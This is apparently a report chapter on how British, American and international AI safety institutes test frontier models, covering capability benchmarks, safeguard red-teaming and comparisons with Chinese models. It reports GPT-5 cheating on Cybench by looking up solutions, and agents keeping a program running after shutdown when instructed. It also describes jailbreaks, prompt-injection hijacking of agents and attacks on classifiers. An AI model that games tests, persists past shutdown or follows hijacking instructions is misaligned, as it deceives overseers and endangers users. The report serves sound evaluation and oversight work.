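The institutes tested software skills partly because AI systems help to build other AI systems. A model that is poor at hacking might still help someone train one that is good at it. The American test, MLAgentBench, gives the agent a working machine-learning program and asks it to improve it. One task is to identify sea creatures more accurately in underwater photographs. US AISI put the results on a common scale:

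score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

An agent that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that equals the best known human entry scores 100%. The institute counted scores below 0% as 0% and scores above 100% as 100%. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% and its predecessor 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. o1 matched the best comparison models.

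UK AISI tested the models on groups of tasks that would take a human expert between a minute and 20 hours. Sonnet and o1 both did fairly well on short jobs such as repairing a faulty server. But on the machine-learning tasks, which take an expert at least an hour, Sonnet succeeded in only 5% of its attempts and o1 in 2%.

One group of tasks in the o1 report was relevant to loss of control. The agent had to leave behind a program that would keep working after the agent was shut down, while an opponent tried to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts, and the upgraded Sonnet in 21%. Both solved more than half of the task's variants at least once in ten attempts. The testers told the models to do this, so the results measure their ability to do it rather than their inclination.

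o1's scores in this domain probably understate the model that the public received. OpenAI had supplied an early version that made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but evidently did not solve the problem completely. On a large set of tasks involving faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, while the older o1-preview succeeded 73% of the time. A new model is unlikely to be that much worse than its own preview. The report warns that a version better optimised for using tools might do better on many of the tests, and makes no claims about any other version.

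### Safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and the results were the most worrying in either report. US AISI took harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other illegal activities from a public collection called HarmBench. It gave Sonnet these requests directly, then with four known jailbreaks, used with little or no modification. A second model scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Sonnet gave no help 98% of the time when asked directly. With each jailbreak, at least half of its answers scored 4 or 5.

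UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with a jailbreak it had developed against the previous version and had not adapted. It worked on 77.8% of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt, and on 97.8% within five attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed on every request, five attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of them, so a few requests must have been consistently harder to get through. This offers little protection, because an attacker can rephrase a request. The model scored 60.1% on a hard science quiz with the jailbreak and 60.6% without it, so an attacker would lose almost none of the model's capability by using it.

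UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. They also noted that developers have ways to prevent misuse outside the model itself, which the institutes did not test. The published report does not mention any change Anthropic made in response.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presents both the biology and the safeguard results as significant shortcomings that raised "alarming questions". This seems fair for the safeguards but goes beyond the evidence on biology, because the model beat the experts only on multiple-choice questions about sequences and was well behind them on planning laboratory work. Weak safeguards matter less when a model can't yet give an attacker much help, but the same weaknesses become more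 dangerous as models improve.

### How far to trust the scores

The institutes warned in both reports that the findings were preliminary and that readers should not take them as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had also spent much less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, which is another reason to treat the scores as lower bounds. UK AISI admitted that it had not run some of the Sonnet tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

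Several models appear in both reports, which provides a further check. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not changed between them, but its score on the eight machine-learning tasks included in both American averages fell from 44% to 30%. US AISI had changed the rules in the meantime, allowing more messages per attempt but capping computing time at two hours. This 14-point change from the testers' own choices is larger than most of the differences between models in the table. The reports are therefore poor evidence about which model was slightly better than another, though they strongly suggest that neither model was a dramatic advance on what was already public.

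### Work on safeguards in 2025

In 2025 both companies let the institutes attack their safeguards over several months, including before and after particular releases. Earlier tests had mainly measured how a model behaved. This time the testers reported flaws to engineers, who changed the system and gave it back for another attempt. Each company published an account of the work on 12 September.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's attempts to get past the company's protections against biological misuse. The project began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (which uses websites and software on a person's behalf) in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what counted as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning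 of the monitors, separate models that check conversations for danger, to see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept shutting them out.

The two teams met roughly once a week, joined by OpenAI's technical staff. When UK AISI found a promising lead, OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that it could investigate further. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to changes in the product, some to better enforcement of its policies, and others to retraining of the classifiers that separate harmful material from harmless. Several of the flaws lay in how parts of the product fitted together, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

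OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding an attack that worked across many requests now took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings. A real attacker would probably have been noticed and banned before finishing. That depends on the bans working, though, and bans were turned off for UK AISI's testers.

The American work with OpenAI examined whether an outsider could take over a user's agent. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first its staff thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent through what it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have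 let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

That speed is impressive, but the episode also shows the limits of testing before release. CAISI had seen the product early and still needed to study the released version to put the attack together, so testing that ended on release day would have missed it.

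Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for jailbreaks and block harmful exchanges. They tested versions protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both before and after those models came out. At critical stages the teams were in contact every day. The institutes found several ways to disguise requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic says that it patched some of these and improved its detection systems in response to others. In one case it decided that a patch would not be enough and redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It does not say how long the fixes took. It also says that it was still using a recent jailbreak, produced by the testers with an automated system, to improve its defences.

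### The developer's control over testing

Critics of voluntary testing can find much support in this history. The company chooses whether to hand over a model, which version and when. OpenAI supplied a faulty early version of o1, and the institutes had no power to demand a better one or to delay the release until they had finished. The company also has a large say in what the public learns. In its safety document for o1, OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests but said they were "not included in this report", and published its own test results there instead.

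Almost all the public detail about the 2025 work comes from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short note that refers readers to the two companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. A company writing about its own flaws can choose which to mention, and will naturally prefer those it has already fixed. If the institutes reported a flaw that the company decided not to fix, it would be hard to detect from the published accounts.

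The companies reply that cooperation gave the institutes far more than a formal demand would have. OpenAI argues that continuing work can go deeper than one-off tests before release, and Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its own experience. This argument has some merit. A law could require a company to hand over a model on a certain date, but it would be much harder to write one that made engineers build special test versions, explain their designs and answer questions every day. A company that expected testers to use its documents against it would also have a reason to write less down. The institutes also had some real independence, since they published the embarrassing safeguard results on Sonnet under their own names.

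Still, neither institute had the power to demand access, so nobody can compare the access they got with what a demand would have produced. The companies' examples are also easy cases. OpenAI had every reason to fix a flaw that could let a stranger into its customers' accounts, whoever found it. Cooperation would be harder if an institute found a problem that a company could fix only by delaying a valuable product, and neither company describes such a case. Trust is also no remedy when companies choose not to take part. It is a good reason to keep the working relationship informal, but a weak reason to oppose minimum legal requirements. OpenAI wrote in 2026 of working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, so it seems to think that legal duties and cooperation can coexist.

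### The agreements that followed

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with American testing agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies also had voluntary agreements with UK AISI.

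The new American agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings, unlike the arrangement Britain accepted in 2023. Specialists from across the American government can take part, and developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not yet released. The announcement does not name the models or include any results.

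Meta was the most notable absentee from voluntary government testing. Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. In August the White House finalised a broader voluntary framework for testing, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that Meta did join OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX in agreeing to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Private auditors would add to the government's tests, but the companies would choose and presumably pay them.

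In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with a scientific institute inside a US standards agency. By November 2026 the institute had been renamed a centre, the White House had taken a more direct interest in it, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This raised concerns about the centre's independence. It could also make companies more careful about what they share, since much of the access they gave in 2025 depended on their trust in the technical staff who received it.

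## Joint tests by the international network of institutes

While the British and American institutes were testing Sonnet and o1 together, they were also helping to set up a larger group. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) ties the network to the scientific cooperation that governments had promised at the Seoul summit.

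The network has no legal powers over developers. Its most concrete work has been three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes ran or scored the same tests on the same models.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of the technology. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the title *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

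The new name fits the change of direction that Britain and the United States had already made with their own institutes. Members now justify the work mainly as a way to build trust in AI so that people will adopt it. The United States has more pointed reasons for taking part, which are to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Still, the joint exercises had been about measurement from the start, so the new name describes them better than the old one did.

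### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, just before the network's launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that at least two of the sets were probably too easy for current models. This mattered little because the institutes wanted to learn how to test together, not to look for dangers.

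One set, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. Another set, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The table gives the scores.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
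| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, a combined measure of precision and completeness) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the first Singaporean score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

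√(p(1 − p)/n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is about 0.5 points for the American score (the margin the Americans published) and 0.8 for Singapore's. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.8²), or roughly 1 point, so the gap between the two scores was more than six times what chance would normally produce.

The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found two causes. One was the limit on how much the model could write, since a model that runs out of space mid-reasoning never reaches an answer. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If it picks the wrong text, it marks a correct answer as wrong.

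Once the teams had fixed these faults, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%:

(10.1 − 3.8) / 10.1 = 0.62

About 62% of the mistakes that Singapore first recorded, or some 83 answers, came from faults in the test. The corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one. Britain's remained 1.6 points lower, about twice the standard error of that difference. This may be because the British team did not use the same worked examples as the other two.

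The SQuAD2.0 gap was even larger, though no team had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave it basic instructions without examples, and the Singaporean team gave it basic instructions with four examples. Someone interested in what a casual user will get might prefer the British figure, while someone worried about a determined attacker would want the American one. The institutes therefore recorded their choices and reported the range of scores that different prompts produced.

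The third set covered fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated the model's ability in other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, summarised the results in the week of the Paris summit. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether their safeguards held outside English. The fuller report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on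 Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The United Kingdom led a smaller strand on hacking, to which France contributed its own test.

An AI model graded the answers and human annotators checked its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the published records of all three exercises, reports that the automatic grader disagreed with the humans more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rates were highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15%. With disagreement this frequent, a difference of a few points between two languages could easily come from the grading.

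Some differences were too large for that, such as in Kiswahili, where the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. Kenyan annotators also found models adding a disclaimer and then giving part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader that mistook the disclaimer for a refusal would miss the harmful content.

### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise was the largest, and the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on hacking.

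For the first strand, institutes adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight other languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so nothing they did had real effects. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that could go wrong, such as posting messages from a file when one of them included a password.

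Singapore ran every task once in each language on two models, which makes 2,808 runs. The report identifies the models only by letters. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed 23%. Model A's pass rate varied between 33% and 57% depending on the language. (The report gives its English score as 57% in one chapter and 60% in another, which is a small comparability problem of its own.)

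These numbers make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent could fail a task by doing harm, refusing a harmless request, or being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that each kind of task needed its own.

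A model could also appear safe because it was less capable. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi generally. The team therefore expects the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

Translation also caused problems because the tools were computer code, and a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Institutes also adapted the content to local life. The Hindi version, for example, replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money. This makes the test more realistic for Indian users but also slightly different from the original.

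This time two AI models graded each run, and the organisers kept their verdicts off the human annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. The better grader disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were generally too lenient. They classed one request, for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, as harmless. Agents sometimes began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure, but the AI graders sometimes passed it.

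### Why settings mattered less than expected

In the hacking strand, the testers examined the test settings directly. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench challenges that the American institute had used to test Sonnet and o1, and on 79 mostly easier challenges from the Intercode set. They made ten attempts at each task, so a full round took 1,190 runs per model. They then changed one setting at a time.

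Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the exception. Model E did worse at high temperatures, but Model F did not, probably because other settings already limited the randomness of its output. (The report's closing recommendations swap the two models.) The choice of test mattered far more than any setting. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench.

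Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also barely improved results, although larger budgets did help when the British institute gave them to stronger models a year later. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might behave differently, and advised testers to first find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model.

The clearest faults were in the tests themselves. One Intercode task gave the agent the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that was impossible on the test computer, so both models failed every attempt. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but two institutes with different versions of the same broken task could get quite different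 scores from the same model.

### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole network up to October 2026, but smaller groups have continued testing together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leaked data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, when no one was attacking them. The network's third exercise had exposed this problem. Britain and Canada included coordinated evaluations in a partnership they renewed in October, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

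The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned to writing guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July, sets out rules to address many of the earlier failures. Testers should start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and check automatic graders against human judgements on a sample. They should also use separate tasks for tuning and scoring, as UK AISI already did.

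The guidance recommends using shared software, in particular Inspect and Moonshot. Inspect, UK AISI's free framework for running tests, sends tasks to a model, connects the model to its tools and records what happens in a standard form. Moonshot is the platform Singapore used. The pilot ran on both, partly to see how well they worked together, and the hacking strand of the third exercise used Inspect. Shared software removes many small differences in code and makes it easier for one institute to inspect another's run. It cannot fix a bad translation or a broken task, and if every institute uses the same software, they may all share its errors.

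The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability, that others have already designed. It excludes safeguard tests, uplift studies, tests of what models do unprompted and assessments that need experts. It also leaves agents to other documents, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies them as a particular focus of the next round. So the agreed methods do not yet cover most of the tests governments rely on to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

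### What membership gives an institute

The exercises produced methods that institutes could share, for example in the work on GSM8K. Singapore's institute might never have corrected its wrong score if nobody else had run the same test.

The joint tests did not produce shared access to unreleased models. All the models named in the published accounts were open-weight, as were both models in the later hacking strand. The third exercise included closed models, but nothing in its report suggests that a developer supplied one before release. Britain and the United States got early access through their own dealings with companies, and the joint tests did not extend that access to Kenya or Canada.

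The work was also unevenly divided. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises and ran the main tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The published records may leave out some work, and a country may have preferred a smaller role. But an institute that has only translated and marked other institutes' runs has had little practice at testing a model alone.

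### Should there be a common standard?

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written before the network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo urged members to work towards consensus on some safety practices, especially the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. A common standard would let one country use another's results, which matters most to countries that cannot afford to repeat the tests. It would also weaken the companies' complaint that every government wants something different.

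The case becomes stronger if testing becomes compulsory, because a company could challenge a result that depended on one institute's choice of prompt. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). They recognised that the network can help make results comparable and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Only four of the network's ten members signed, and the United States was not among them.

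One objection is that the science is not ready. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the participants at San Diego could not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be. A fixed prompt may also suit one model and not another, which would make a uniform test unfair. Standard questions, once public, can end up in the training data of the models they are supposed to test.

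Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, about who writes the standard. The automatic graders in the third exercise did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya did not control the scoring for Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member of the network. A standard built on such graders would entrench their weaknesses for the countries least able to correct them.

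These objections are stronger against a single rigid test than against common rules for marking and reporting. The network's guidance is roughly consistent with this. Testers should mark all models by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do. This approach would have caught the parsing fault in GSM8K while still allowing the three SQuAD2.0 scores to differ, since they measured different things. It seems sensible, though the members have yet to show that it works for agents.

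### China's absence

China has never been a member of the network and was not a party to the Seoul statement that led to it. American policy now makes Chinese membership even harder, because the United States takes part in the network to "counter authoritarian influence" and is therefore unlikely to invite China.

The security argument for keeping China out is reasonable, but it applies mainly to secret tests. Institutes that discuss how to test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking may reveal what they know about both, and a rival could use that knowledge. The joint exercises, however, relied largely on public questions and open-weight models, and the network has published its main lessons. Chinese testers could have taken part in the GSM8K comparison without learning anything sensitive.

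China's absence from the joint tests matters because it has frontier developers of its own. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one reported different scores for the same model, there would be no joint procedure for exchanging logs and finding the cause, as Singapore and its partners did in 2024. Each government could then dismiss the other's result as politically motivated, even if the scores differed because of a limit on answer length.

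## American tests of Chinese open-weight models

Developers publish the weights of most leading Chinese models, so a government with enough computing power can download and test them without China's cooperation or the developers' permission. Since 2025 the American institute, CAISI, has published assessments devoted to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai). It has also included models from Alibaba in some of its comparisons. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

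CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check their setup, they repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same scores. They also used a prompt Z.ai had written for mathematics questions; the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

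A developer that hasn't agreed to a test can't set a deadline for it, supply a faulty early version or object to publication. But this kind of testing usually starts only after the weights are public, when nobody can recall them.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking. The table, from CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, shows the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved.

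| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

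CAISI's headline finding, that DeepSeek lags behind American models, is true of the frontier but misleading for a company choosing a model to run on its own computers. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, and gpt-oss was the only American model in the set that a user could download. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's full table and lost only on the two hacking tests.

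All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had testing agreements with the institute at the time. MeriTalk noted that the tests left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have made the American models look less reliable.

Cheating accounted for a small part of GPT-5's lead in hacking. When CAISI reviewed records of Cybench runs, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5 solved three of the 40 tasks only because of these lookups, that would explain just 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

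The cost comparison was much less robust. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. On those figures, V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5 mini. CryptoRank objected that CAISI had used the prices of the companies' online services and ignored that users could run DeepSeek's model locally. It also pointed to newer DeepSeek models, outside the evaluation, that had cut prices by more than half with no loss of performance. Halving V3.1's cost would bring it to about 77% of GPT-5 mini's, making DeepSeek the cheaper choice.

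CAISI's later work supports the critics on this point. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Hijacking, misuse and censorship

In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details.

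The difference is large, but American models are vulnerable too. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model.

To test for misuse, CAISI sent the models plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, while the American models complied with 8%. Developers have had time to train their models against a common jailbreak, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how those models would respond to a new one. An attacker who has the weights may not need a jailbreak, because further modification can remove a model's tendency to refuse. The 94% figure matters most to a business that builds a product on DeepSeek's model and relies on the model's own refusals.

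CAISI measured censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) puts DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. On a larger set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

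The measure covers only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda could still score well. It also cannot be used to judge Chinese models in general. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions for the testing company Vals AI and got mixed results. For instance, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

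### Open and hosted models under different conditions

The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 shows how hard it is to test open and closed models in the same way. CAISI reached the American models through online services and, for the safeguard tests, left their companies' filters on, as ordinary customers would find them. It ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded it would. The safeguard tests therefore compared the American models and the protections around them with GLM-5.2 alone.

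This is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker can get, but a poor way to compare how well Chinese and American companies train their models to refuse. It also doesn't show how Z.ai's own online service behaves, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI switched the American filters off for the capability tests.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although the American closed models held out longer against attacks developed by CAISI's automated system. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models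 did.

### Measuring how far a model lags

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

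p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 14.1

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time. The lag in months is based on when the best American models reached V4 Pro's score.

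The choice of benchmarks largely explains why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Some of the public questions may have been in V4 Pro's training data, but PortBench also requires longer, more independent work, so its wider gap doesn't prove that they were. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking ones that favor American models, but outsiders can't repeat the private tests.

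### Can an American institute judge a rival?

CAISI has good reasons to test these models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and CAISI argues that the models' flaws may put developers, consumers and national security at risk. The developers' own published results are incomplete. For example, Z.ai published none on hacking, security or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

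However, NIST also tasks the centre with helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This mandate gives the centre an incentive to choose comparisons that favour American companies, as it did in 2025 by comparing mostly closed American models with open Chinese ones.

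CAISI's scores are more trustworthy than the way it presents them. Anyone can download the same weights and rerun the public tests, so a false result would be easy to expose. CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion with its own tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but Britain has less to gain from making American models look good.

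### The British measurement of the gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how many months open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. For each open model, testers found the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

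GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February, four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI also ran the models on a 32-step cyber range, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimates an overall gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

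That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was already below the frontier, so its gap there was longer than seven months. UK AISI treats range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably made the gap look slightly longer than it was. A larger token budget did not change which closed models the open models matched.

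Other estimates are similar but leave some doubt about how much the gap has narrowed. In 2025 the AI Security Institute cited external data that put open models four to eight months behind on general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

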